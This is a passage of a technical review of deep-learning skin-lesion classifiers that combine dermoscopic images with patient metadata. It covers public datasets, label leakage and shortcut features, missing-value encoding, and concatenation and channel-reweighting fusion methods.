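# Combining dermoscopic images with patient data in deep learning for skin-lesion diagnosis: methods and evidence on reliability

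## Skin lesions, dermoscopy and the data recorded about the patient

A skin lesion is any spot, patch or growth that differs from the skin around it. Most are harmless but a few are cancers, so a doctor has to judge which kind a lesion is and whether to cut it out. Researchers have tried to automate part of that judgement since at least 1994, when Binder and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from ordinary moles. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes that study as promising but limited by its small sample.

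Today's classifiers learn from thousands of labelled photographs. Many receive only the photograph, while some also receive patient metadata, which are non-image facts stored with the photograph, such as the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body. Dermatologists use such facts routinely, but whether they improve a program's diagnoses depends heavily on which photographs and facts the researchers had.

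### What dermoscopy shows

Dermoscopy is the viewing or photographing of a lesion through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures below the skin surface. Without it, light reflected from the outer layer hides much of what lies beneath. Some dermatoscopes reduce this glare by resting on the skin through a film of gel or alcohol. Others use polarized light, which reaches deeper layers and cuts surface reflection (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024, *BCN20000*). Public datasets include both polarized and non-polarized images. *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2020) reports that deeper structures show up more often under polarized light, and that particular colours and patterns stand out under one kind of lighting or the other.

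Dermoscopy shows more detail than an ordinary photograph. Under the dermatoscope, a mole usually has symmetrical colours and structures, while a melanoma is usually chaotic. A dermatofibroma, a harmless fibrous growth, most often has a net of lines around a white centre. An angioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, appears as sharply bounded red or purple lumps. In *The SLICE-3D dataset*, Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024) report that their images, cropped from photographs of the whole body, resemble smartphone pictures and show fewer features than dermoscopy does.

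### The main diagnoses

Melanoma is a cancer of melanocytes, the pigment-producing cells. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues attribute 75% of deaths from skin tumours to it, although it is not the most common skin cancer. Simple excision can cure it at an early stage. A melanocytic nevus, the ordinary mole, is a benign growth of the same cells, and much of the early research dealt only with telling melanomas from nevi.

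Basal cell carcinoma is a common cancer that rarely spreads to other organs but destroys surrounding tissue if untreated. Squamous cell carcinoma arises in cells of the middle and outer layers of the skin and is usually not life-threatening, though it can be aggressive. Actinic keratosis is a sun-induced, often scaly patch that may progress to invasive squamous cell carcinoma, and specialists disagree on whether it is a precursor or an early form of the cancer. Seborrheic keratosis, sometimes called a senile wart, is benign. Datasets often group it with related benign growths, including lichen planus-like keratosis, which can look so much like melanoma that doctors often remove it to rule melanoma out.

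The borders between these categories are partly a matter of convention. In HAM10000, a widely used dermoscopic dataset, Bowen's disease, a squamous cell carcinoma that has not yet invaded deeper tissue, is in the same class as actinic keratosis. In PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian dataset of smartphone photographs, it counts as squamous cell carcinoma. In SLICE-3D, actinic keratosis is labelled "indeterminate", neither benign nor malignant. A classifier trained on one dataset can therefore be less accurate on another simply because the two define their classes differently.

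### Why biopsy is the reference standard

A classifier needs correct labels for training and testing, and dermatologists' visual diagnoses are not reliable enough to provide them. In *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, Chiou, Omiye and colleagues asked the treating dermatologists at Stanford to record their diagnoses before the biopsy result came back. Their first choice correctly separated malignant from benign in 79.3% of lesions. It identified only 57% of melanomas, rising to 94% when any of their top three diagnoses counted. A dermatologist had already found all of these lesions worrying enough to biopsy, so the figures apply to hard cases rather than everyday practice.

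Histopathology, the microscopic examination of removed tissue, settles most of these doubts. *PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. A surgeon takes a fragment of skin, the laboratory fixes it in formaldehyde, inspects it, processes it and prepares slides, and a pathologist reads the slides and makes the diagnosis. Some diagnoses remain uncertain even then. At Stanford, a consensus conference reviewed every pigmented lesion that looked severely abnormal or worse. Tschandl and colleagues excluded cases in which the pathologist favoured a nevus but could not rule out early melanoma, which made the labels cleaner but removed some of the lesions for which a second opinion would be most useful.

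Doctors do not remove every harmless mole, so benign labels often rest on weaker evidence. In HAM10000, a nevus counted as benign if it stayed unchanged over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. Other typical benign lesions entered the dataset if two experts independently gave the same unequivocal diagnosis. Some facial keratoses entered after confocal microscopy, which images living skin at near-cellular resolution.

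The method used to confirm a diagnosis thus varies with the diagnosis. In PAD-UFES-20, biopsy confirmed every cancer but only 24.6% of the nevus images and 6.4% of the seborrheic keratosis images. A field recording whether a biopsy took place would reveal part of the diagnosis (label leakage), and HAM10000's public records in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive contain such a field. The camera used can also indicate the diagnosis. In HAM10000, 94% of the images from one Viennese follow-up system show nevi. Pathology confirmed only 1.2% of that system's images, compared with all of the Australian images.

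### What dermatologists ask and what datasets record

In a consultation, the dermatologist notes where the lesion is, how large it is and whether it is raised or ulcerated, and asks whether it itches, hurts, bleeds or has changed. Background risk factors also matter, including skin type, sun exposure, contact with chemicals, and earlier cancers in the patient or the family. For melanoma, the number of moles is an established criterion. *Integrating Patient Data Into Skin Cancer Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Höhn, Hekler and colleagues, 2021) cites thresholds of more than 100 common moles or more than four atypical ones.

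The patient's other lesions also provide information. An odd-looking mole is less alarming when the patient has many similar ones than when it stands out from the rest. Dermatologists call a mole that stands out in this way an "ugly duckling" sign. The sign is especially useful in patients with many atypical nevi, where judging each lesion in isolation would produce many false alarms.

Höhn and colleagues found 11 studies that combined images with patient data. Ten used age, ten used sex and eight used body site. Three used lesion size, three used lesion elevation and only two included symptoms such as itching or bleeding. The choice largely depends on which data are available. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (2022), a systematic review, covered 106,950 openly available images and found age recorded for 76.4% of them, sex for 77.5%, body site for 74.4% and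 skin type for only 2.1%.

Much of the evidence on patient metadata comes from seven public datasets. ISIC, a partnership of universities and companies, maintains an archive of skin images and has run competitions on them since 2016. According to ISIC, its 2019 collection draws on HAM10000, BCN20000 from Barcelona, and images from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. *MILK10k* (2025) introduced the newest of the seven datasets, which pairs two kinds of photograph for each lesion and covers 48 diagnoses.

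| Dataset | Image type | Size | Patient metadata | Basis of the labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Dermoscopic | 10,015 images | Age, sex, site | Pathology for 53.3%; follow-up, expert consensus or confocal microscopy for the rest | Tschandl and colleagues |
| ISIC 2019 | Dermoscopic | 25,331 training and 8,238 test images | Age, sex, site | Mixed, as in its sources; pathology for every cancer in the Barcelona part | ISIC; Hernández-Pérez and colleagues |
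| SIIM-ISIC 2020 | Dermoscopic | 33,126 images, 2,056 patients, 584 melanomas | Age, sex, site | Pathology for all melanomas and 1,424 benign lesions; monitoring or expert agreement for the other 31,118 | Rotemberg and colleagues |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Smartphone photographs | 2,298 images, 1,641 lesions, 1,373 patients | Up to 21 fields, including symptoms and history | Biopsy for 58.4%, including every cancer; dermatologists' consensus for the rest | Pacheco and colleagues |
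| MILK10k | One close-up and one dermoscopic image per lesion | 10,480 images, 5,240 lesions | Age, sex, site, skin tone | Pathology for 95.7% | *MILK10k* |
| MIDAS | Dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs, mostly from 15 and 30 cm | 3,830 images (1,187 dermoscopic), 1,290 lesions, 796 patients | Age, sex, site, skin type, personal history of melanoma, lesion length and width | Pathology for 81.1% of lesions; the rest are benign-looking controls without biopsy | Chiou and colleagues |
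| SLICE-3D | Crops from total-body photographs | 401,059 lesions, 1,042 patients, 393 cancers | Age, sex, site, hospital; also measurements computed from the image | Pathology for every cancer; clinical examination for nearly all benign lesions | Kurtansky and colleagues |

The large dermoscopic datasets mostly record age, sex and lesion site. PAD-UFES-20 has 21 fields, but its images are smartphone photographs, and SLICE-3D contains crops from total-body photographs. Evidence that symptoms or family history help a classifier therefore comes mainly from images that show less than dermoscopic ones, so patient data may add more to them. MIDAS partly fills this gap by linking dermoscopic images to a personal history of melanoma, but it is small, and Stanford AIMI's *MRA-MIDAS* release contains only the images from Stanford.

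Even the shared fields differ in precision. BCN20000 rounds age to five-year steps and divides the body into six areas, so a lesion on the scalp and one on the lip both count as "head/neck". PAD-UFES-20 distinguishes 15 regions, including the nose, lips, ears and scalp. Its other fields include the lesion's two diameters and whether it itches, hurts, is raised, or has bled, grown or changed. They also cover the patient's skin type, smoking, alcohol use, pesticide use, cancer history, parents' countries of origin, and whether the home has piped water and a sewage system. Only age and region are always present, and the rest depend on what the patient could answer.

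These patients came from a free clinic programme in 11 towns of one Brazilian state. Most descend from European immigrants and have worked on farms in strong sun, and their average age is about 60. Household plumbing may well help predict the diagnosis in that population but be of little use in another. The dataset also has only 52 melanoma images, so any claim about melanoma based on it alone is weakly supported.

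Software calculated most of the metadata columns in SLICE-3D, such as border irregularity, colour contrast and diameter, from the photographs themselves, so the dataset contains much less additional information than its columns suggest. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* separates these measurements from "basic metadata" like age, sex, location and hospital. The distinction matters for any comparison with an image-only model, which receives no patient metadata, because a gain from a border measurement still comes from the image.

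Test results are less trustworthy when the training and test data overlap. ISIC 2019 includes HAM10000, so testing a model on HAM10000 after training it on ISIC 2019 is not external validation, which requires data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Several images within a collection may also show the same lesion or the same person. Researchers guard against this with a patient-level split, which keeps all of a patient's images in either the training or the test set. SIIM-ISIC 2020, PAD-UFES-20 and SLICE-3D supply the patient identifiers this requires. The ISIC 2019 training file identifies lesions but not patients, and ISIC's MILK10k page lists no patient identifiers.

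### How a network turns an image into numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. A convolutional neural network, the usual type of image classifier in this field, passes small filters across the grid. Each filter multiplies the values in a patch by a set of weights and adds them up, giving a high result wherever the pattern it detects occurs. Further layers apply filters to those results, combining simple edges and colour changes into larger structures. The network then reduces the output of each filter in the last layer to a single number, typically by averaging it over the whole image, and the list of these numbers is the feature vector.

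Common networks produce 1,024, 2,048 or more such features, as Höhn and colleagues note. A last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each diagnosis and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights to bring those probabilities closer to the known labels. No one chooses the features by hand, and few have a name a dermatologist would recognise. Fusion, the step that combines image information with patient metadata, usually starts from this feature vector, so the model combines a few facts about the patient with a thousand or more numbers about the image.

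### How to measure accuracy

Suppose a model examines 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas and 950 are nevi. The figures are invented for illustration.

| True diagnosis | Model answers "melanoma" | Model answers "nevus" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Melanoma | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Nevus | 190 | 760 | 950 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 45 of 50 melanomas, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 760 of 950 nevi, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, here 805 of 1,000, or 80.5%. Only 45 of the 235 lesions the model flags are melanomas (19%), because nevi are much more numerous.

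A model can reach high plain accuracy without recognizing any rare disease. In this example, a program that always answered "nevus" would score 95% and miss every melanoma. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating the share of correct answers within each diagnosis and averaging those shares. The model in the example scores (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85%, while the program that always answers "nevus" scores 50%. The gap between plain and balanced accuracy widens with more diagnoses. HAM10000 has seven classes, and 6,705 of its 10,015 images show nevi, so always answering "nevus" would give 67% accuracy but only 14% balanced accuracy. The best of six baseline image-only models that Hernández-Pérez and colleagues trained on BCN20000's eight diagnoses reached a balanced accuracy of 46%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

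Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cutoff, the score above which the model classifies a lesion as melanoma. Lowering the cutoff catches more melanomas but causes more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible cutoffs. It equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. For example, if two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, and three nevi score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the melanoma scores higher in five of the six melanoma–nevus pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

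A classifier with a good AUC may still lack a usable cutoff. Chiou and colleagues ran ADAE, a published melanoma classifier, on the dermoscopic images in MIDAS and found an AUC of 0.82. At the cutoff in use, ADAE detected 96.9% of melanomas but ruled out melanoma in only 13.1% of the other lesions, so it would have spared very few patients a biopsy.

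## Why patient data can help a diagnosis, and how it can mislead

Skin lesions that look the same are more likely to be cancer in some patients than in others, so facts about the patient can change a diagnosis even when the image is the same. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the probability of cancer changes. The result is reliable only if each fact is linked to the disease in the same way in the clinic as in the training data, which is doubtful for many recorded fields.

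### Bayes' rule for an image and patient data

Let D stand for the disease, I for the image and M for the patient metadata. The probability of disease, given both inputs, is:

P(D | I, M) = P(I | D, M) × P(D | M) / P(I | M)

The vertical bar means "given". P(D | M) is the probability of disease in patients with these metadata before anyone looks at the image. P(I | D, M) is the probability that a diseased lesion in such a patient would look like this one. The same formula holds for "no disease". Dividing one version by the other cancels P(I | M) and leaves the odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Logarithms then turn the multiplication into addition:

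log-odds(D | I, M) = log-odds(D | M) + log [ P(I | D, M) / P(I | no D, M) ]

The last term is the log likelihood ratio of the image. It is positive when this appearance is more common among diseased lesions than among healthy ones. The metadata set the initial estimate, and the image raises or lowers it.

Before considering the image, the chance that a lesion is melanoma can differ a good deal by body site. In SIIM-ISIC 2020, a dermoscopic dataset, 4.0% of head and neck lesions are melanomas, compared with 1.5% of torso lesions, calculated from the counts in Rotemberg and colleagues. *PRISM* (Bouzon, da Rocha and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that takes the image network's probabilities and adds the evidence from each metadata field in turn, so a doctor can see how each fact changes the estimate.

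### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two patients have lesions with the same appearance, which is eight times as common in melanomas as in harmless moles. One patient is young and belongs to a group in which 1 in 500 lesions is a melanoma. The other is old and belongs to a group in which 1 in 50 is.

| Patient | Probability before the image | Odds before | Odds after (× 8) | Probability after the image |
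|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Young | 0.2% | 1 to 499 | 8 to 499 | 1.6% |
| Old | 2% | 1 to 49 | 8 to 49 | 14% |

If the clinic refers everyone above 5%, the old patient sees a specialist and the young one does not. If the young patient's lesion is a melanoma, the model has missed it, whereas an image-only model might have caught it. With equal numbers of young and old patients, the overall melanoma rate is 1.1%, and an image-only model would give both patients a probability of 8.2%, which is high enough for a referral.

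The arithmetic behind this decision is sound. Of 1,000 young patients with a lesion like this, about 16 have melanoma, so referring them all would send about 984 people to a specialist needlessly. A doctor who takes age into account reasons in the same way. If the probabilities are right and referral becomes worthwhile at a 5% risk, the missed melanoma is a consequence of the referral rule rather than an error.

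The harm falls on young patients, though. For a young patient's lesion to cross the threshold, its appearance must be about 26 times as likely if it is melanoma as if it is not, compared with 2.6 times for the old patient. Sensitivity among the young can therefore drop while overall accuracy rises. A clinic might reasonably set a lower threshold for young patients, who have more years of life to lose, but Bayes' rule does not determine that choice. The figure of 1 in 500 must also match the patients the clinic sees. A young person who comes because a mole has changed is probably at higher risk than the average for that age, and a model that ignores this will probably underestimate that risk.

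### When the image means different things in different patients

The example used the same factor of eight for both patients, which is correct only if melanomas look the same at every age and so do harmless moles. Statisticians call this assumption conditional independence, meaning that once the diagnosis is known, the metadata provide no further information about the image. If it holds, a model can compute one score from the image and another from the metadata and add them.

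The ugly duckling sign violates the assumption, because the likelihood ratio of the same image depends on the patient's other moles. A model that adds separate scores for the image and the patient data cannot represent this dependence. A more flexible model could, but it would need enough examples of each diagnosis in each kind of patient, which small datasets rarely provide. Bouzon and colleagues accept the simpler assumption for that reason.

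Patient data can also mislead when the same evidence is counted twice. Wrinkles and sun damage around a lesion may reveal the patient's age, so the age field repeats some of the evidence already in the image score. Fields can also overlap with each other, as when a lesion that has grown is also recorded as changed. According to Bouzon and colleagues, such overlap pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 but usually doesn't change which diagnosis ranks first.

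The damage therefore appears mainly in calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its diagnoses are correct. On PAD-UFES-20+, an enlarged collection of 16,318 smartphone images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.025 for one image-only network. With patient data added, it was between 0.052 and 0.066 for all four networks tested. On the dermoscopic images of MILK10k, the gap often shrank, in one network from 0.153 to 0.075, so the direction of the effect depends on the dataset.

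### Four reasons a field can predict the diagnosis

A metadata field can raise test accuracy without giving a doctor useful information about the patient. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the label in the dataset but would not hold where the model will be used. Whether a field is a shortcut depends on why it predicts the diagnosis, and there are four main possible reasons.

A patient detail may be a true risk factor. Age is one, since sun damage builds up over a lifetime. In the SIIM-ISIC 2020 dataset, the average age was 57.7 years for patients with a melanoma and 49.6 for the rest. Such a link should have the same direction in any clinic, though its strength may differ.

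The field may also be a true risk factor whose strength differs between the training data and the clinic. Most of the hospitals behind SIIM-ISIC 2020 run clinics for high-risk patients. The Viennese patients typically have many moles and a personal or family history of melanoma, and one Brisbane study included people under treatment for advanced melanoma. A 30-year-old in such a clinic is therefore likely to be at higher risk than a typical 30-year-old. A model that learned there that 1 in 100 lesions in young patients is a melanoma would give the young patient in the worked example a 7.5% probability of melanoma instead of 1.6%, and would lead to many unnecessary referrals of similar patients. Subtracting one constant from all the log-odds would correct the model if melanoma were rarer in the new clinic by the same factor in every group, but not if the relation between age and risk were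 different.

A field may instead predict the diagnosis because of how the data were collected: whom doctors photographed, whose lesions they removed, or which hospital sent the images. Rotemberg and colleagues found this problem while assembling their dataset. Patients with a melanoma had photographs from 5.9 dates on average, and the others from 3.4, probably because doctors watch melanoma patients more closely. The number of photographed lesions per patient also differed. The team matched patients on that number, which removed 4.1% of the images and brought the averages to 16.2 and 16.1. Without this matching, a model could have learned to treat a large number of photographed lesions as a sign of melanoma. Hospital names carry the same risk when one hospital contributes mostly excised lesions and another mostly moles under observation. SLICE-3D, the dataset of total-body photographs used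 in a 2024 competition, includes the hospital as a field.

The remaining possibility is label leakage, in which someone filled in the field because of the diagnosis.

### Fields that give the answer away

Besides age, sex and body site, the ISIC archive stores several fields that leak information about the diagnosis. *Combining Image Features and Patient Metadata to Enhance Transfer Learning* (Thomas, 2021) prints a sample record from the dermoscopic HAM10000 data that includes three of them. "Benign malignant" gives the lesion's status as benign or malignant. "Melanocytic" records whether the lesion arose from pigment-producing cells, and a yes in effect narrows the dataset's seven classes to melanoma and nevus. "Diagnosis confirm type" records how the doctors established the diagnosis. Thomas describes the patient information as age, sex and site but never lists which columns entered the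 networks, so a reader cannot rule out that leakage contributed to the reported improvement.

The field recording how a diagnosis was confirmed can be nearly as informative as the diagnosis itself. In SIIM-ISIC 2020, doctors had biopsied every melanoma but only 4.4% of the benign lesions. A program that ignored the image and called every biopsied lesion a melanoma would have a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 95.6% and an AUC of 0.98. It would be useless to a doctor deciding whether to biopsy, because that field would still be empty.

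PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian smartphone dataset, has a similar flag, spelled "biopsed". According to Pacheco and colleagues, up to three senior dermatologists examine each lesion, and surgeons remove it if the group identifies a tumour. If the group agrees that there is none, nobody orders a biopsy. The flag therefore records expert opinion. Every cancer image shows a biopsied lesion, but only about a fifth of the other images do, so 81% of the images with a positive flag show cancer and no image with a negative flag does.

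Pacheco and colleagues list the flag with the identifiers rather than the 21 clinical features. Zhuo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GAMF-Net*, a classifier for the same smartphone images, leave it out because it is so closely tied to the confirmation of the diagnosis. Cheslerean-Boghiu, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based interpretable multi-modal data fusion for skin lesion classification*, ranked PAD-UFES-20's fields by their correlation with the diagnosis and trained models on the top five and top ten. Such a ranking favours any field that correlates with the diagnosis, including those that leak it, so someone who knows how the clinic filled in the form has to remove the leaking fields first.

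### How a missing value can carry information

An empty field can also predict the diagnosis if staff complete the form more carefully for some lesions than for others. Rocha and Krohling (2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, kept only the PAD-UFES-20 images with complete entries in 11 clinical fields. Comparing their counts with those for the full dataset shows which images were excluded.

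| Diagnosis | All images | Images with complete records | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 845 | 845 | 100% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 192 | 192 | 100% |
| Melanoma | 52 | 52 | 100% |
| Actinic keratosis | 730 | 273 | 37% |
| Nevus | 244 | 72 | 30% |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 235 | 40 | 17% |

All 824 discarded images show non-cancerous lesions, so a program that answered "not cancer" whenever one of these fields was blank would never be wrong. Rocha and Krohling attribute the pattern to only biopsied lesions having complete data. That cannot fully explain it, because the biopsy rates in the original dataset imply only about 253 images of biopsied non-cancerous lesions, but 385 images of non-cancerous lesions have complete records. Still, staff plausibly questioned and measured patients more thoroughly when surgery was likely.

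Each way of handling gaps in patient data has a drawback. Deleting incomplete records, for example, changes the mix of patients. In Rocha and Krohling's version of the dataset, it raises the share of cancers from 47% to 74%. Cheslerean-Boghiu and colleagues also deleted incomplete records, and their test set ended up with 288 basal cell carcinomas but only 24 nevi and seven seborrheic keratoses, too few to measure accuracy on those two diagnoses.

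Filling missing fields with a placeholder or a "missing" category keeps those patients in the dataset, but it lets the model learn from the fact that a value is missing. Zhuo and colleagues explicitly give their network this information through a mask that marks which fields have values, partly because missingness can help prediction. However, they tested the model only with the gaps that occur naturally in PAD-UFES-20. In a clinic where fields are blank because a nurse was in a hurry, the same mask would mislead the network.

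Bouzon and colleagues skip a missing field by setting its likelihood to 1 for every diagnosis, which adds log 1, or zero, to each score. The fact that the field is empty therefore does not affect the prediction. This lowers accuracy on the dataset somewhat but makes the model depend less on one clinic's recording habits. The likelihoods for filled-in values still come from the patients whom staff chose to question.

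A missing value can also have more than one meaning. In PAD-UFES-20, a cell is empty when no value exists but contains "UNK" when the patient did not know the answer. A program that merges the two no longer distinguishes gaps left by staff from questions the patient could not answer.

### Pen marks, rulers and dark corners

Researchers have studied shortcuts in skin images for longer than shortcuts in patient data. The best-known image shortcut is the ink that surgeons often draw on the skin around a lesion before they remove it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a study of ordinary photographs, raises the possibility that doctors are more likely to outline the more suspicious lesions. A network trained on such images can learn to associate ink with melanoma.

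In 2018, Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested how gentian violet, a surgical ink, affects a network already certified as a medical device in Europe. They used dermoscopic images of 107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas. The network produced more false alarms on marked nevi, and heat maps of the pixels that most influenced it highlighted the ink. M3 India's *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2019) summarises the results.

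Scale bars in an image can cause similar errors. In a later study, Winkler, Sies, Fink and their colleagues superimposed them on dermoscopic images. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but four of the scale bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means that the network classified every harmless mole as a melanoma.

*CAMEO* (2026) cites a finding by Bissoto and colleagues that classifiers trained on ISIC images and an older dermoscopic atlas stayed accurate after the lesion was removed from the images. The classifiers were probably using the rulers, ink, hair and frame borders that remained.

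These marks are common. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found dark corners or borders in 9,187 of the 25,331 ISIC 2019 training images, ruler marks in 3,445 and ink in 621. Such counts depend on the annotator, since the annotations used in *ICON decomposition* (2026) list only 260 images with a ruler in the same dataset. However common it is, a mark can become a shortcut only if it occurs more often with some diagnoses than with others. *ICON decomposition* tested this dependence by adding an artificial microscope artefact to the ISIC 2019 images at nine levels, from 10% to 90%, and training a network on each version. The networks' reliance on the artefact varied with the level.

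Patient data can contain the same clues in a simpler form. A network has to learn what ink looks like, but it can use a column for the hospital or the biopsy directly. MILK10k even includes a software-generated score for pen ink in each image, so a model that receives this score as metadata does not have to detect the ink itself. Testing on images from the same dataset will not expose the problem, because the shortcut improves results there too. Detecting it requires images from another hospital, or an experiment that changes the patient data but not the image.

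## How models combine an image with a table of patient data

Designers convert the patient data into numbers and choose where those numbers enter the network to be combined with the image's feature vector. In some designs, the patient data can only raise or lower the probability of a diagnosis, much as the prior probability does in Bayes' rule. In others, they also change how much weight the network gives each visual pattern. Designs also differ in how they handle missing patient data.

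### Turning a patient's record into numbers

Body sites have no natural order, so numbering them 1 to 8 would imply a false ranking. Most models use one-hot encoding, which gives every possible answer its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. *Fusing Metadata and Dermoscopy Images for Skin Disease Diagnosis* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues) uses 17 columns for the dermoscopic HAM10000 images: two for sex, 14 for body site and one for age. Pacheco's doctoral thesis, *Combining heterogeneous data and deep learning models for skin cancer detection* (2020), uses only 11 for the dermoscopic ISIC 2019 images, which have eight body sites. *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (Barua, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the 21 fields of PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian smartphone dataset, into 81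 columns.

Age is already a number, and most models only rescale it, for instance by dividing it by 100. In the simplest networks, the score for a diagnosis then changes by the same amount with each year of age. Cutting age into five-year bins and one-hot encoding them removes that restriction but leaves fewer patients for learning each weight. One team in the review by Höhn and colleagues compared the two encodings and found that the single number worked better.

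Some encodings also include facts about the image files. *Skin Lesion Classification Using Dermoscopic Images and Clinical Metadata Insights* (Ahammed, 2025) describes a 15-number representation in which age, image count and image size each take one number. Image count and size depend on how a clinic takes and stores photographs, so a model could easily use them as shortcuts.

A hypothetical 70-year-old man has a lesion on his face, and nobody recorded whether it has bled. His form has four fields (age, sex, body site and bleeding), with three options for body site (head or neck, trunk, limbs). His age becomes 0.70, his sex (1, 0) and the site (1, 0, 0). There are several ways to encode the blank bleeding field.

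| Treatment of the blank | Columns for bleeding | Can the network detect the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | yes 0, no 0 | Yes, because a real answer always contains a 1 |
| "Unknown" category | yes 0, no 0, unknown 1 | Yes |
| Imputation with the most common answer | yes 0, no 1 | No, it looks like a definite "no" |
| Imputation plus availability mask | yes 0, no 1, mask 0 | Yes, from the mask |

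With the "unknown" category, the whole record is (0.70, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Imputation fills a gap with a plausible value, and it is the only one of these methods that leaves no sign that the value was missing.

Missing values in numerical fields need more care, because zero has a meaning there. If the model divides age by 100, zero stands for a newborn. Barua and colleagues instead standardize age and lesion diameter by subtracting the training average and dividing by the spread, so zero stands for an average patient. The winner of the patient-data task in the 2019 ISIC challenge coded missing ages as −5, according to *A study on the fusion of pixels and patient metadata* by Nunnari, Bhuvaneshwara and colleagues. In a plain weighted sum, −5 would act like a very young age, but a network with a hidden layer (an intermediate layer followed by a nonlinear function) can learn to treat it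 separately because no patient has that age.

The method for handling missing patient data matters more when more values are missing. Li and colleagues filled in the average age and the most common sex and site, but each field was blank for only about 50 to 100 of 10,015 images. By contrast, *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Christopoulos, Spanos and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32% of the patient-level values in PAD-UFES-20 are missing. Only two of the 11 studies that Höhn and colleagues reviewed explained in detail how they handled missing values.

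### Concatenation

The simplest way to fuse the inputs is concatenation, which appends the metadata to the image feature vector and passes the longer vector to the classifier. Nine of the 11 studies in the review by Höhn and colleagues did this. Call the image features x and the encoded metadata m. If a single layer follows, it computes this score for each diagnosis:

score = w · x + v · m + b

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Training sets the weights w and v and the constant b. The metadata term, v · m, shifts the score by the same amount whatever the lesion looks like, which is the conditional-independence assumption again. Hidden layers after the concatenation allow exceptions, such as a visual pattern that counts for more in older patients, but the network has to learn these exceptions from the training data.

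Suppose the invented patient's image yields two features, x = (2, 1), and the model computes one score, the log-odds of melanoma versus an ordinary mole. The image features have weights 0.5 and −1.5, age has weight 2, the other fields have weight 0, and the constant is −2.

score = (0.5 × 2) − (1.5 × 1) + (2 × 0.70) − 2 = −1.1

Log-odds of −1.1 correspond to a probability of 25%. A 30-year-old with the same image would get −1.9, or 13%. The 40-year age difference multiplies the odds of melanoma by 2.2 here, as it would for any other image.

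If the man's age is missing and the program enters a zero, the model treats him as a newborn, and the score drops to −2.5 and the probability to 7.6%. Filling in 54, the average age that Nunnari and colleagues report for ISIC 2019, gives 19%. An image-only model would give neither figure. The constant of −2 was learned together with an age term that usually adds about 1, so scores are generally too low when that term is left out.

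The model receives far more numbers from the image than from the patient metadata, and Cheslerean-Boghiu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such a mismatch biases the model towards the larger input. If all features have similar sizes and the weights start out random, the spread of a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. For 2,048 image features and 11 metadata values, this rough calculation gives an image part of the score that initially varies about 14 times as much as the metadata part. Early training therefore mostly adjusts the image weights, which explains the bias.

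Pacheco's remedy is to shrink the image vector first. An extra layer condenses it to h features, and a "combination factor" c sets the share of the final vector that comes from the image:

h = d × c / (1 − c)

Here d is the number of metadata values, and the model rounds the result where necessary. With d = 11 and c = 0.8, the model keeps 44 image features. By the same rough calculation, the image part of the score then varies only twice as much as the metadata part. This reduction loses visual detail, since 44 numbers replace a thousand or more.

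The ratio of image features to metadata features varies widely between published models. Three studies in the review by Höhn and colleagues reported ratios of 112 to 28, 128 to 80, and 2,048 or 4,096 to 11. Only the team that used 112 to 28 tested other ratios, and the choice strongly affected its results. Pacheco acknowledges that the number of features does not fix their influence, because training can give a few metadata columns very large weights. With enough data, training can therefore partly offset the initial ratio.

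### Reweighting the image features

Li and colleagues objected that concatenation does not let the metadata directly influence the visual features. If only a few diseases occur at a certain site, they argued, knowing the site should suppress the evidence for all the others. Their design, MetaNet, does this by multiplying the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. A feature map, or channel, is the grid of results from one filter.

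The 17 metadata values pass through a layer with, for example, 1,024 outputs, followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Another layer produces one number for each channel, often 2,048 of them. A sigmoid function, written σ, squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The network then multiplies every value in channel k by the k-th number:

new x_k = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · m))_k × x_k

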